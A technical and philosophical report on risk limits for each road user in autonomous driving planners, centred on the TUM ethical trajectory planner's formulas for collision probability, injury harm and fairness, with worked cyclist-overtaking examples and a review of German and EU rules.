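# Risk Limits for Each Road User in Autonomous Driving Planners and Learned Policies

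## Risk limits in driving: what they are and where they came from

In automated driving, a risk limit is the highest risk that a vehicle's planned movement may impose on any one person in traffic. The software estimates the risk to each person separately and rejects a movement that exceeds the limit for anyone, even if it would save time, unless every alternative also exceeds the limit. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have built the best documented planner of this kind and published its code. Risk limits draw on robotics and on moral philosophy about uncertain harm.

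When an automated vehicle (AV) comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a car approaches in the other lane, it has three options. A human driver would choose between them without much thought, but they put risk on different people. The AV can pass close to the cyclist and keep mostly to its own lane, which puts most of the risk on the cyclist. It can pass with a wide gap, which lowers the cyclist's risk but takes the AV well over the centre line and endangers its own occupants and the people in the oncoming car. Or it can stay behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which puts very little risk on anyone but delays the AV's occupants. In an explainer, bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, similarly notes that when an AV moves closer to a cyclist, a collision becomes more likely and the expected injury more severe.

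In this report, a road user is anyone the AV's choice can put at risk, including the AV's own occupants. Pedestrians and cyclists are vulnerable road users because they have no protective shell.

### What a planner does

The planner is the part of the AV's software that determines where the vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Other components supply it with the positions of nearby road users and a forecast of where each of them may go. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the TUM planner, which uses this information to generate a set of candidate trajectories. Each candidate is a possible path and the speeds along it, expressed in coordinates that run along and across the road. The planner scores each candidate by adding up terms for progress, risk and comfort, then selects the one with the lowest score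 among those that pass its quality checks. The AV drives the first short step of that trajectory, and the planner starts again with new data.

A planner repeats this several times a second, so the AV never commits to a whole overtaking manoeuvre. If the oncoming car speeds up, the next round of candidates has different risks and the AV can drop back. A, B and C each stand for many candidates with slightly different gaps and speeds.

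A learned policy, by contrast, maps the observed situation to an action through training rather than written rules. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, mention two ways to obtain one. Developers can train it to imitate human driving, as they did with ChauffeurNet, a 2018 system for real roads, or they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards right actions and punishes wrong ones. Behind the cyclist, such a policy may output only the steering and acceleration that amount to B. It need not also generate A and C or calculate a risk for each option, so there may be no list from which to remove options that exceed a limit. An engineer who wants a limit then has to build it into the training or add a separate check on the policy's output before the car acts on it.

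In 2021 Geisslinger and colleagues were sceptical that ethics could be entrusted to a learned policy, because it can make unwanted decisions in situations that are rare in its training data, and people have trouble reconstructing why it acted as it did. They also cite Amitai and Oren Etzioni's warning that observing people teaches a vehicle what is common, which is not necessarily what is ethical. If drivers habitually pass cyclists too closely, a policy that imitates them well will do so too. The contrast with a transparent planner is somewhat overdrawn, though, because the TUM planner of 2022 takes its forecasts of other road users from a neural network. Given the risk figures, an investigator could retrace why the program preferred C to A, but it would be much harder to explain the forecast behind those figures.

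### Risk as a cost and risk as a limit

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. TUM-style planners use the expectation value. They calculate the risk to each road user on a candidate trajectory as the probability of a collision times the harm. Harm is the estimated severity of that person's injury if the collision happens, on a scale from 0 to 1, and excludes property damage.

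This definition lets a planner compare a likely scrape with an unlikely catastrophe, but it can also assign them the same risk. A certain harm of 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm both come to 0.01. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have criticised technical definitions of risk as too limited. Hansson objects that probability and severity leave out who exposes whom to the risk, with what intention and with whose consent. A planner cannot find out what the cyclist consents to, but it can keep the cyclist's risk separate from everyone else's. Whether it does depends on how the designer uses the number.

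One way is to treat risk only as a term in the planner's cost function. The planner then trades risk against time and comfort according to weights the designer sets. If progress has enough weight, or the cyclist is slow enough, the planner chooses A. The weighted sum sets no upper limit on the risk to the cyclist.

A limit on total risk contains such a point, but it doesn't account for who bears the risk. A trajectory could pass even if the cyclist bore nearly all of it. The total also grows with the number of people present, so a crowded street might reach the limit even though each person's risk is tiny. With a limit for each road user, the planner checks each person's risk separately and rejects the trajectory if anyone's risk exceeds the limit, as long as an acceptable alternative remains.

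Hansson gives an example from outside traffic in which a limit on total expected deaths and a limit on each person's risk lead to opposite decisions. Gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who would have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 probability of dying from its toxic effects. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas. A limit of one expected death in total would allow the managers to send the repairman but not to release the gas, while a limit of 1 in 100 on each person's risk would allow only the release.

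Hansson holds that a rational decision-maker may refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair to a single individual. That seems right, but refusing leads to about nine more deaths on average, and a limit on each person's risk does not account for them. A planner with such a limit therefore still needs to weigh total risk when choosing among the trajectories that meet the limit. The TUM planner keeps risk in its cost function for this purpose.

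### From dilemmas to the ethics of risk

Much of the early debate about the ethics of AVs concerned a different kind of case, the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In its common form, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the automotive version, the car's software chooses instead of a bystander.

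Geisslinger and colleagues give three reasons why the comparison is poor. The deaths in the trolley problem are certain, but nobody knows whether the AV's close pass of the cyclist will end in contact. The bystander has two options, whereas an AV has a continuous range of trajectories, which in the cyclist example includes any number of gaps between A and B. The trolley story also usually omits how the situation arose, which one may need to know before assigning responsibility. In the cyclist example, the oncoming driver may be speeding.

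Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, concluded in 2014 that an AV's decisions before certain crashes have a moral component. In 2016 he argued for moving from trolley problems to risk management. One of his reasons was that a vehicle under strict rules may do something dangerous to obey them, because the rules ignore probability. Roff (2018) objected in *The folly of trolleys* that the fixation on these dilemmas distracts experts from design choices in how the vehicles learn, many of which she considered far more morally important.

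A 2014 Google patent described how an AV might position itself in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. In a survey published in 2016 by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, most participants said that AVs that minimise overall harm were the most moral, but they tended to prefer riding in AVs that would protect their passengers at all costs. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial incentive to move risk from the people who buy the car to the people outside it.

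Geisslinger and colleagues compare this with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles. Studies found that bull bars increase the risk to vulnerable road users, and the European Union prohibited them. Software is harder to regulate because an inspector can see a bull bar, but a tendency to drive slightly nearer to cyclists than to trucks would show up only in the code or in a great many recorded passes. Unlike a human driver's habit, this tendency would also be shared across vehicles. As bidt points out, developers fix these decisions in advance and every similarly programmed vehicle repeats them.

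The conflict between passengers and other road users may be milder than the 2016 survey suggests. In a study where outcomes were uncertain rather than guaranteed, Krügel found that participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. It is less clear whether they would also pay for a car that takes such risks on their behalf.

Official bodies moved in the same direction. The 2017 report of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims. It did not object to reducing the expected number of victims when nobody yet knows who they would be. The European Commission's 2020 expert group went further, treating dilemmas as a limit case of risk management, according to Geisslinger and colleagues.

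The trolley problem fits into the risk framework if every probability and every harm is set to 1. The total risk is then 1 on one track and 5 on the other, so a planner that minimises total risk hits the one person. A limit for each road user doesn't help, because somebody's risk is 1 whichever way the vehicle goes. The planner has to use its fallback, which is whatever it does when no candidate meets the limit. Risk limits are much more useful when the AV is behind the cyclist, because it still has an acceptable option.

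The 2021 framework combined three costs: the total risk, the differences in risk between people, and the greatest harm that anyone might suffer. It had no risk limit. The 2022 planner introduced one, called "maximum acceptable risk".

### Why the limit cannot be zero

With a risk limit of zero, the AV could not choose A, B or C. Even C carries some risk, because the cyclist might fall and the AV might fail to stop in time. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that accepts no chance of collision rejects every path and stands still. Geisslinger and colleagues cite this problem as the reason that anyone who deploys AVs has to accept some residual risk.

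Philosophers who start from rights run into the same difficulty. Hansson observes that if a person's right not to be killed included a right against every act that might kill her, nobody could drive a car in the town where she lives. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes a 1 in 10 probability of running over a pedestrian as unacceptable and a 1 in 1 billion probability as acceptable, since otherwise nobody could drive.

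A line must lie somewhere between the two, but it is hard to draw one from a theory of rights. Robert Nozick noted in 1974 that the natural rights tradition counts even the theft of a pin as a violation, and so sets no minimum size for harms that are certain. It is hard to see how the tradition could then justify a minimum probability of harm. According to *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to derive such a limit, and it is implausible to set one without regard to the benefits involved. This is a difficulty for planners that use risk limits, because their central parameter is a similar kind of number.

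Hansson avoids this difficulty by granting everyone a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden only if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking from which the exposed person gains. Requiring only that the benefits to somebody outweigh the risk would be too lax, because one person's gain could then justify any exposure of another. Requiring each particular risk to bring the exposed person a greater benefit would be too strict, because it would stop nearly all traffic. Reciprocity works better, since drivers accept risk from others who accept the same risk from them, but it doesn't cover a cyclist who never drives and so puts no comparable risk on the people in the AV.

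Applied to the road, this rule means judging the traffic system as a whole by what it does for cyclists and whether they get a fair share of its advantages. This test is more demanding than a fall in the average number of injuries, but it does not give a planner the figure required for a single overtaking manoeuvre. The philosophical question also remains open. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) finds "notorious puzzles" in the right against being put at risk and suggests rethinking the concept of risk to make progress.

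For now, authorities decide this implicitly. When they set a town's speed limit or a rule on safe distances, they weigh risk against traffic flow without stating how much risk is acceptable. A risk limit in software requires someone to specify that amount as a number.

Before engineers can apply a risk limit, they have to estimate the risk to each road user on each candidate trajectory. This requires sorting road users into classes, because the same impact injures a cyclist far more than the driver of a truck. They then need a filter that rejects trajectories over the limit, and a fallback for when no candidate passes. The value of the limit affects how the AV drives only once these parts are in place. Engineers must also verify that the stated probabilities match what happens on the road, since an AV that underestimates the chance of hitting the cyclist will choose A and still report that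 it kept within the limit. For a learned policy, they also have to impose the limit during training or check each trajectory before the vehicle executes it.

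## Estimating the risk to each road user on each candidate trajectory

Behind the cyclist, the planner needs a risk figure for each person on each option: A, the close pass; B, the wide pass that takes the AV over the centre line; and C, staying behind. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, sets out the TUM calculation step by step. For a candidate trajectory u and a moment t within it, the risk to one road user is

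R(u, t) = p(u, t) × H(u, t)

where p is the collision probability and H the harm at that moment.

Multiplying p by H is trivial, but finding them quickly is difficult, because the planner replans from scratch ten times a second and needs both numbers for every candidate trajectory, every nearby road user and every tenth of a second ahead. Several of the method's simplifications exist to save computing time, but the load is still considerable. TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the public code for the planner, takes around 48 hours to run the 2,000 scenarios of the TUM evaluation in ten parallel threads with a graphics processor, or roughly a quarter of an hour of one thread's time per scenario.

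### Two seconds of candidates

The planner starts from a reference path, a line of waypoints along the lane centres from the AV's position to its destination. The path doesn't specify speeds or account for other road users. To generate candidate trajectories, the planner picks several sideways offsets from the path and several speeds for the AV to have at the end of the planning period. The speeds range from the lowest to the highest that the AV could reach by then. The planner then draws a smooth curve from the AV's current state to each combination of offset and speed, so five offsets and five speeds give 25 candidates.

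The curves are polynomials that minimize jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For sideways motion, the planner fixes position, speed and acceleration at both ends. These six conditions require a fifth-order polynomial, which has six coefficients. For motion along the road, the planner leaves the final position open, so a fourth-order polynomial is enough.

The planning period is always 2.0 seconds, because candidates of different lengths would be hard to compare. In Geisslinger's preliminary experiments, longer periods took more computing time without significantly improving the results. A period of 1 second was too short to assess the risks of overtaking properly, so the AV could get into danger it had not anticipated.

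A two-second planning period can also be too short to cover a full pass. Suppose the AV drives at 15 m/s and gains 10 m/s on the cyclist. Getting from 15 metres behind to 15 metres in front takes 3 seconds, during which the AV and an oncoming car at the same speed come 90 metres closer. If the oncoming car is 80 metres away when the pass begins, the two will meet before the pass is over. But they come only 60 metres closer within the planning period, so the first calculation assigns B almost no risk from the oncoming car. The risk appears in later rounds, when the AV may already be beside the cyclist and need time to drop back.

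### From a forecast to a collision probability

For each road user the planner gets a forecast from Wale-Net, a neural network that the Munich group had published earlier. Its inputs are the road user's positions over up to 2 seconds, the past positions of others nearby, and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network produces an expected position (μx, μy) and a two-dimensional normal distribution around it, with standard deviations σx and σy and a correlation ρ. One can picture the distribution as a smooth hill over the map, highest where the road user will most likely be. Its height at a point (x, y) is

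f(x, y) = exp(−z / (2(1 − ρ²))) / (2π σx σy √(1 − ρ²))

z = (x − μx)²/σx² − 2ρ(x − μx)(y − μy)/(σx σy) + (y − μy)²/σy²

The developers train the network to minimise the average of −ln f at the places where road users actually went. A narrow hill in the wrong place produces a much larger loss than a wide one, so training pushes the width towards the size of the errors in the training data.

To turn the hill into a collision probability, the planner lays the AV's planned outline on the map and takes the volume of the hill above it:

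p ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy, over the rectangle that the AV will occupy

The other road user has a length too, so the planner uses three distributions, one each for the centre, the front and the rear.

Suppose that in A the side of the AV passes 1.0 metre from the cyclist's predicted path, and that the sideways standard deviation of the forecast is 0.4 metres. If we treat the cyclist as a point, a collision requires a deviation of more than 2.5 standard deviations towards the AV, which has a probability of about 0.006. In B the distance is 1.9 metres, but the AV has to swing out first and draws level later in the planning period, when the standard deviation has grown to, say, 0.7 metres. A collision then requires a deviation of more than about 2.7 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.003, so nearly doubling the distance only halves the probability.

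The TUM model covers only uncertainty about where other road users will go, and omits errors in detecting and locating them and in controlling the AV itself. Geisslinger lists these errors as open points and notes that they are hard to combine, because perception also relies on neural networks whose errors may depend on one another. The omission matters most for close passes. If the AV's sensors place the cyclist 20 centimetres too far to the right, the true distance in A is 0.8 metres, or 2 standard deviations, and the probability is about 0.023, nearly four times the planner's figure.

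A normal distribution has only one peak. When a cyclist may either continue straight on or turn left, a single normal distribution covering both possibilities can peak between them, where the cyclist is unlikely to go.

Part of the distribution of the cyclist's predicted position lies over the hedge, where the cyclist won't ride, so the probabilities within the drivable area add up to less than 1. Geisslinger points out that this leads the planner to underestimate the collision probability. If a fifth of the distribution lies off the road, the remaining probabilities should all be a quarter higher. Ignoring the road's edges can also produce small collision probabilities where a collision is impossible, such as across a solid barrier.

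The integral also counts a collision only if the two shapes overlap at the moment in question. It therefore misses positions on the far side of the AV that the cyclist could reach only by going through it, which should count as collisions too. These positions hardly matter for the narrow forecast in A, but when a forecast is several metres wide, much of its probability can lie beyond the AV. Geisslinger left out the exact calculation because it would take too long.

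### From a collision to harm

The planner estimates harm from the change in velocity that a person undergoes in the crash. For road user A in a collision with road user B (here the letters stand for the two parties and not for the overtaking options), this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m and v are the masses and speeds and α is the angle between the directions of travel. The square root is the closing speed. It equals the difference between the two speeds when both travel the same way and their sum when they meet head-on. The fraction follows from the conservation of momentum if the two parties move on together after the impact: each undergoes a share of the closing speed equal to the *other* party's share of the total mass.

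If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car's velocity changes by 90/1,590 of that speed, about 0.6 m/s, and the cyclist's by 1,500/1,590, about 9.4 m/s. The people in the car would feel a bump. In a head-on collision between two cars of equal mass, each travelling at 15 m/s, the closing speed is 30 m/s and everyone's velocity changes by 15 m/s. This is why B can be dangerous for the AV's occupants even if a collision with the oncoming car is very unlikely.

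A logistic curve then converts the velocity change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c0 − c1 Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger took the coefficients from a regression on US crash data from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Crash Report Sampling System. There is one curve for people inside vehicles and another, with higher harm at the same Δv, for people without a protective shell. The term c_area accounts for which side of the vehicle is hit. Each additional metre per second of Δv multiplies the odds H/(1 − H) by exp(c1).

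The curve was fitted to a yes-or-no outcome, whether the crash led to an injury of at least grade 3 on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS3+), which doctors class as serious. H is therefore the probability of a serious injury, and using it as a measure of severity assumes that the two rise together. Risk is defined as probability times harm, so here it is the probability of a collision times the probability of serious injury in that collision, which equals the probability of being seriously injured. A risk of 0.001 means one chance in a thousand of a serious injury from the trajectory, if the estimates are right.

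A drawback of the threshold is that all injuries above it count the same. Two crashes with an equal chance of serious injury get the same H, even if one would usually break a leg and the other would usually kill. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to avoid ranking such outcomes and expressly left open whether death or a lifelong disability is the greater harm. Their motive is understandable, but a planner should arguably still distinguish a broken leg from a death.

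The planner also has very little information about the people involved. It has to estimate vehicle masses, and it cannot determine how many people are in an oncoming car, where they sit or what safety equipment the car has. A full minibus gets a single harm value, as does a car with only a driver. Age and gender are available in principle, but the model excludes them on ethical grounds, so a frail cyclist gets the same harm value as a fit one.

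In the raw data, impacts on the driver's side were worse than those on the passenger's side because the passenger seat is often empty. Geisslinger removed this bias by treating the two sides symmetrically. The origin of the data is harder to correct for. The coefficients are based on crashes in the United States, but the Munich group also tested the planner on scenarios from Europe and China.

Finally, a logistic curve never reaches zero, so the model predicts some harm even at Δv = 0. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because two objects at a standstill do not collide, but a real crash can also leave one party's velocity almost unchanged, as with the car that hits the cyclist. The curve fits worst at such small velocity changes, so it overestimates the harm to the AV's occupants in that collision.

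### One figure for each road user

The planner now has about twenty risks for each road user on each candidate, one for every tenth of a second, and needs a single figure to compare candidates. It takes the largest:

R(u) = max over t of R(u, t)

Adding up the risks at each moment would count the same accident several times. If a cyclist swerves into the AV's path 1.2 seconds from now, they will probably still be in it at 1.3 seconds. The planner cannot calculate how strongly the risks at different moments depend on each other, because Wale-Net predicts a separate distribution for each moment and nothing that links them. Geisslinger therefore accepts the highest risk at any moment as an approximation of the risk over the whole trajectory.

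Using the maximum collision probability over a trajectory can underestimate the risk, because the probability of a collision at *some* moment is never lower than the probability at the worst moment and may be much higher. Suppose the collision probability is 0.001 at each of twenty moments. If collisions at different moments are completely dependent, the overall probability is 0.001, the same as the maximum. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 0.02. The actual probability is somewhere in between. The maximum also ignores duration. A quick pass and a slow pass of a cyclist get the same risk if their worst moments are equally bad, although the cyclist spends longer next to the car in the slow one.

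Collisions with different road users are another matter. The planner treats these as independent and combines them by calculating the chance that none of them happens:

R_AV = 1 − (1 − R_1)(1 − R_2) … (1 − R_n)

Here R_1 to R_n are the risks to the AV's occupants from collisions with each of the n other road users. Because R can be read as a probability of serious injury, the formula is exact if the collisions are independent. The formula would be hard to justify if R measured severity in some other sense. For small risks, the result is almost the same as the sum of R_1 to R_n.

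Collisions are probably not independent in a tight situation. A wobbling cyclist may cause both the AV and the oncoming driver to swerve, which raises the probability of both collisions at once. Geisslinger acknowledges that the formula neglects interaction between road users.

When they check risks against the limit, Geisslinger and colleagues combine collisions in this way only for the AV. For every other road user, they count only a collision with the AV. The planner cannot reliably detect the other dangers to these road users, since some of the vehicles that threaten the oncoming driver may be beyond the range of the AV's sensors. It also leaves out collisions between other road users that it can observe. Geisslinger argues that these risks do not depend on which trajectory the AV chooses and so cannot help the planner choose.

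That holds only within the model, where nobody's movement depends on the trajectory under consideration. On a real road, an oncoming driver who finds the AV on the wrong side of the centre line may swerve into a tree, or brake so hard that the car behind hits them. The AV would have caused that risk by choosing B, but the planner's estimates would not include it.

### The three options in numbers

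The table gives invented risks for the cyclist example. They are much higher than one would expect in ordinary traffic, so that the differences are easy to see.

| Option | AV occupants | Cyclist | Oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close pass | 0.00015 | 0.0015 | 0.00006 |
| B: wide pass | 0.00095 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |
| C: stay behind | 0.000004 | 0.00008 | 0 |

In A, the cyclist's risk is 0.0015, the product of the collision probability of about 0.006 from the earlier example and an assumed harm of 0.25. On the reading above, about one such pass in 670 would seriously injure the cyclist. The same collision has a harm of only 0.015 for the people in the AV, so their risk from it is 0.00009. A collision with the oncoming car has a probability of 0.0001 and a harm of 0.6, which adds 0.00006 and brings their total risk to 0.00015. The oncoming driver's total risk is 0.00006, the same as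 the risk to the people in the AV from that collision, because the cars have equal masses and undergo the same velocity change.

Trajectory B halves the cyclist's risk but raises the probability of a head-on collision to 0.0015. At a harm of 0.6, the risk from a head-on collision is 0.0009 for the oncoming driver and the same for the AV's occupants, who also face a risk of about 0.00005 from a possible collision with the cyclist.

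On trajectory C, the only risk to the cyclist is the small risk that they fall and the AV cannot stop in time. The risk to the oncoming driver is zero because the AV stays in its lane, although a strict calculation with normal distributions would give a tiny positive number because a normal density never reaches zero.

The three risks add up to 0.00171 for A and 0.00265 for B. A planner that compared only totals would prefer A, the close pass, to B, even though the cyclist bears almost 90% of the risk in A. All three risks are far lower for C than for A or B, and its only disadvantage is that it takes longer.

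### Why EthicAR's figures are not comparable

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the same formulas for harm and for the maximum over time in EthicAR, a reinforcement-learning driving agent trained with risk as a cost. But it estimates collision probability so differently that the two sets of risk values can't be compared.

Their estimate has two stages. The program first checks whether the outline of the AV and that of the other road user would overlap if both moved exactly as expected. If they don't overlap at a given moment, the collision probability for that moment is 0. If they do, the program calculates the Mahalanobis distance D between the AV's planned position and the road user's expected position, which is the distance measured in standard deviations of the forecast. It then converts D into a probability with the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of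 freedom. For two degrees of freedom the conversion has a simple form:

P = exp(−D² / 2)

P is 0.61 at a distance of one standard deviation, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. It is the probability that the road user ends up farther from its expected position, in standard deviations, than the AV's planned position is, not the probability that the two vehicles touch. P is therefore 1 when the AV's planned position coincides with the road user's expected position, however wide the forecast is.

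Suppose an AV 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is centred on the expected position of a road user, who is treated as a point. If the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.5 metres in both directions, the TUM probability, which is the volume under the forecast's probability density over the car's footprint, is 0.93. If the standard deviation is 3 metres, the probability is only 0.13, because the road user could be in many other places. EthicAR's formula gives 1 in both cases. As the forecast widens further, the TUM probability approaches 0, while EthicAR's value approaches 1 even if the AV is some way off the expected position.

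This is arguably cautious, since it assigns a high risk when little is known about where somebody will be, but the first stage can underestimate risk. In both A and B, there is clear space between the expected outlines of the AV and the cyclist, so EthicAR puts the collision probability at 0 for both. It therefore doesn't distinguish between passing the cyclist at 1 metre and at 1.9 metres, which is the difference this example is about. Li and Okhrin use the first stage to avoid demanding calculations for road users who are clearly separated from the AV. A margin around the outlines would have avoided most of the same calculations without assigning a near miss a collision probability of 0.

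A risk limit set on one scale therefore cannot be converted to the other by a constant factor, because the close pass has a positive risk on the TUM scale and zero risk on EthicAR's, while a road user directly in the AV's path with a very uncertain forecast has nearly eight times as much risk on EthicAR's scale as on the TUM scale.

Two further details make EthicAR's risks harder to interpret. First, the agent chooses a planning time between 0 and 2 seconds, and the maximum risk is taken only over that time. A shorter plan along the same path can therefore never have a higher risk than a longer one, and it may have a lower risk only because it ends before the dangerous moment. The TUM planner avoids this by using a fixed period. Second, for pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin added random noise to the path the person actually followed in the recorded data instead of forecasting one. This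 is reasonable in a simulation, but a car on the road cannot know that path in advance.

### Risk from the other road user's side

All of these estimates are based on what the AV knows. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong basis for judging the risk to somebody else. In its example, an AV overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The AV may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it knows its own plan, while the people in the other vehicle do not know what is about to happen and may feel in considerable danger. A cyclist who has not noticed the car behind is in a similar position.

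They distinguish two ways in which risk can differ between the two sides of a possible collision. Severity can differ, as it does between a car and a truck, and so can each side's uncertainty about the other's movements. They say that the TUM planner accounts for neither. They overstate the problem with severity, since the TUM formula assigns the cyclist a velocity change about seventeen times the car's. They are right about uncertainty, because the planner uses its own uncertainty about the cyclist but has no term for the cyclist's uncertainty about the AV.

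To test whether this matters, Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise one of three costs. The egoistic cost adds up the AV's own risks over the planning period, the altruistic cost adds up the risks as the other road users would estimate them, and the collective cost is the average of the two. They ran the planner on 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were at a T-junction, 71 involved merging lanes, and 65 were recorded on an American motorway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, with the other road users' uncertainty set to low, moderate and high.

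The collective planner lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with the egoistic planner, and raised the AV's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The purely altruistic planner did worst overall because it put a lot of risk on the AV without consistently reducing the others' risk much below the collective planner's level.

The AV's driving also changed. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective planner waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario with the collective cost, the AV accelerated into a narrow gap when the others' uncertainty about it was low, and dropped back to a larger gap when their uncertainty was moderate or high. This seems sensible, because a driver whose intentions are obvious can reasonably take a gap that would alarm people who didn't expect it.

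It is less clear how much the percentages prove. The baseline planner ignores everyone else's risk, so the comparison does not show an improvement over the TUM planner, which already counts the risk to all road users. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the levels of uncertainty by hand instead of measuring them. They multiplied the standard deviations in a forecast of the AV's movements by a scaling factor that was the same for all road users in a scenario. They explain that models of how others predict an AV are still in their infancy. For technical reasons, they also had to keep the AV's speed in the severity formula when calculating the others' risk, and they expect the two sides to differ more with a better severity model.

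A more serious limitation is that the simulated traffic did not react to the AV. A driver's uncertainty about the AV could raise the planner's risk cost, but it could not make the driver brake suddenly or swerve, which is how surprise leads to injuries on the road. The simulations therefore show a reduction in the quantity that the planner was minimising, but they do not show whether fewer people would be hurt.

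The cyclist's point of view could matter for two reasons. Being put in apparent danger may be bad in itself, in which case the cyclist's uncertainty belongs in a separate measure of fear or discomfort, because adding it to the probability of injury would mix two different things. A surprised cyclist may also be more likely to swerve, which the forecast of the cyclist's movement should take into account. Wale-Net can't currently do this because it predicts the cyclist's movement from past positions and the road layout, so its forecast for the next two seconds is the same whether the planner is considering A or C. If the forecast also depended on the AV's plan, p would include the effect of surprise and still be a probability of serious injury.

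## Sorting road users into classes, and what a wrong class does

A planner has to classify a road user as a cyclist before it can estimate how badly a collision would injure them. In the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, the class determines which of two harm curves applies, the one for people with a protective shell or the one for people without. It also determines the mass the planner assumes, because cameras cannot measure a vehicle's mass.

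When comparing trajectories, the planner can also give a person's risk more or less weight depending on whether they are responsible for the danger. The estimate of the risk itself stays the same. Other distinctions, such as age and gender, are ruled out on ethical grounds and partly by law.

### What the law forbids

Germany's ethics commission published a code in 2017 that rules out distinctions by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, similarly bars a vehicle's accident-avoidance system from weighing lives by personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one human life or another. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) describes the 2021 act as the first national framework for level 4 vehicles, which need no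 human driver within a defined area of operation. As bidt points out, the German rules also call for the protection of third parties and vulnerable road users, so they require some distinctions between road users.

The European Union has similar rules in Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. Where a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". A separate clause forbids manufacturers to rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside it. The system "should" also take vulnerability into account when avoiding or mitigating a collision, which is a weaker requirement than the "shall" in the other two clauses. A March 2026 amendment added requirements for automated valet parking but kept approval tied to the annex that contains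 these clauses.

The ban on weighting applies only when a risk to life is unavoidable. An AV behind a cyclist can usually avoid that risk by waiting, so the wording of the EU clause would not obviously stop a manufacturer from giving elderly cyclists a wider gap in everyday traffic. Geisslinger and colleagues went further and kept traits such as age out of the harm model altogether.

Leaving age out also prevents a use of it that would protect people. Age affects injury in much the same way as the lack of a protective shell does, and an impact that would only bruise a younger person may seriously injure an older one. A planner that took age into account would assign an older cyclist a higher harm and keep further away. The best argument for leaving age out is probably that a planner that gives extra weight to a frail person's risk gives less relative weight to the risk of the healthy person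 next to them. The German and EU rules are meant to keep the choice between those two people out of software.

Some categories describe both a type of road user and a personal characteristic. The EU regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that the system may have to detect and respond to, but using a wheelchair also usually indicates a disability. A sensible reading would let the planner use physical facts, such as the person's height, speed and lack of a protective shell, but forbid it to value the person's life differently. This separation is difficult in practice because the harm model uses a single number between 0 and 1 for both the physical estimate and its weight in the decision.

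### The responsibility discount

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road against a red light. The AV can brake in its lane, which leaves the pedestrian with a risk of 0.0008, or brake and swerve, which puts a risk of 0.0005 on a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. A planner that only minimised total risk would swerve. Many people would find this unfair to the cyclist, and the responsibility discount is a way to reflect that view.

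Geisslinger applies the discount to the part of the cost function that averages the risk over all n road users:

(1/n) × Σ (1 − r_i) R_i, with 0 ≤ r_i < 1

Here R_i is the risk to road user i and r_i is that person's degree of responsibility. With r = 0.5, the pedestrian's risk of 0.0008 counts as 0.0004, which is less than the cyclist's 0.0005, so the AV stays in its lane. Any r above 0.375 has the same effect if the two options are otherwise equal in the cost function. The AV then accepts 0.0003 more total risk to spare the cyclist.

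The factor must stay below 1, because at 1 this part of the cost would ignore the pedestrian. Geisslinger also warns that if the discount exceeded the person's share of the cost, the AV would try to increase the risk to whoever broke the rules. The formula that Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2022 does not fully exclude this. They divide the sum of the risks by n but not the sum of the discounts, so taken literally each person's weight is 1/n − r_i. With five road users (n = 5) and r = 0.3, the weight is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and this part of the cost falls as the person's risk rises. Geisslinger's dissertation divides both sums by n, which keeps every weight positive.

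To decide who is responsible, the planner calculates a legal reachable set for each road user, which is the area that person could physically reach by a given moment while obeying the traffic rules. For example, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s towards a red light is 6 metres from the stop line. In two seconds the cyclist could travel 10 metres, but the legal set ends at the line. The cyclist is not responsible for a possible collision 4 metres before the line, because it lies inside the set. If the possible collision is 2 metres beyond the line, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it and gets a discount.

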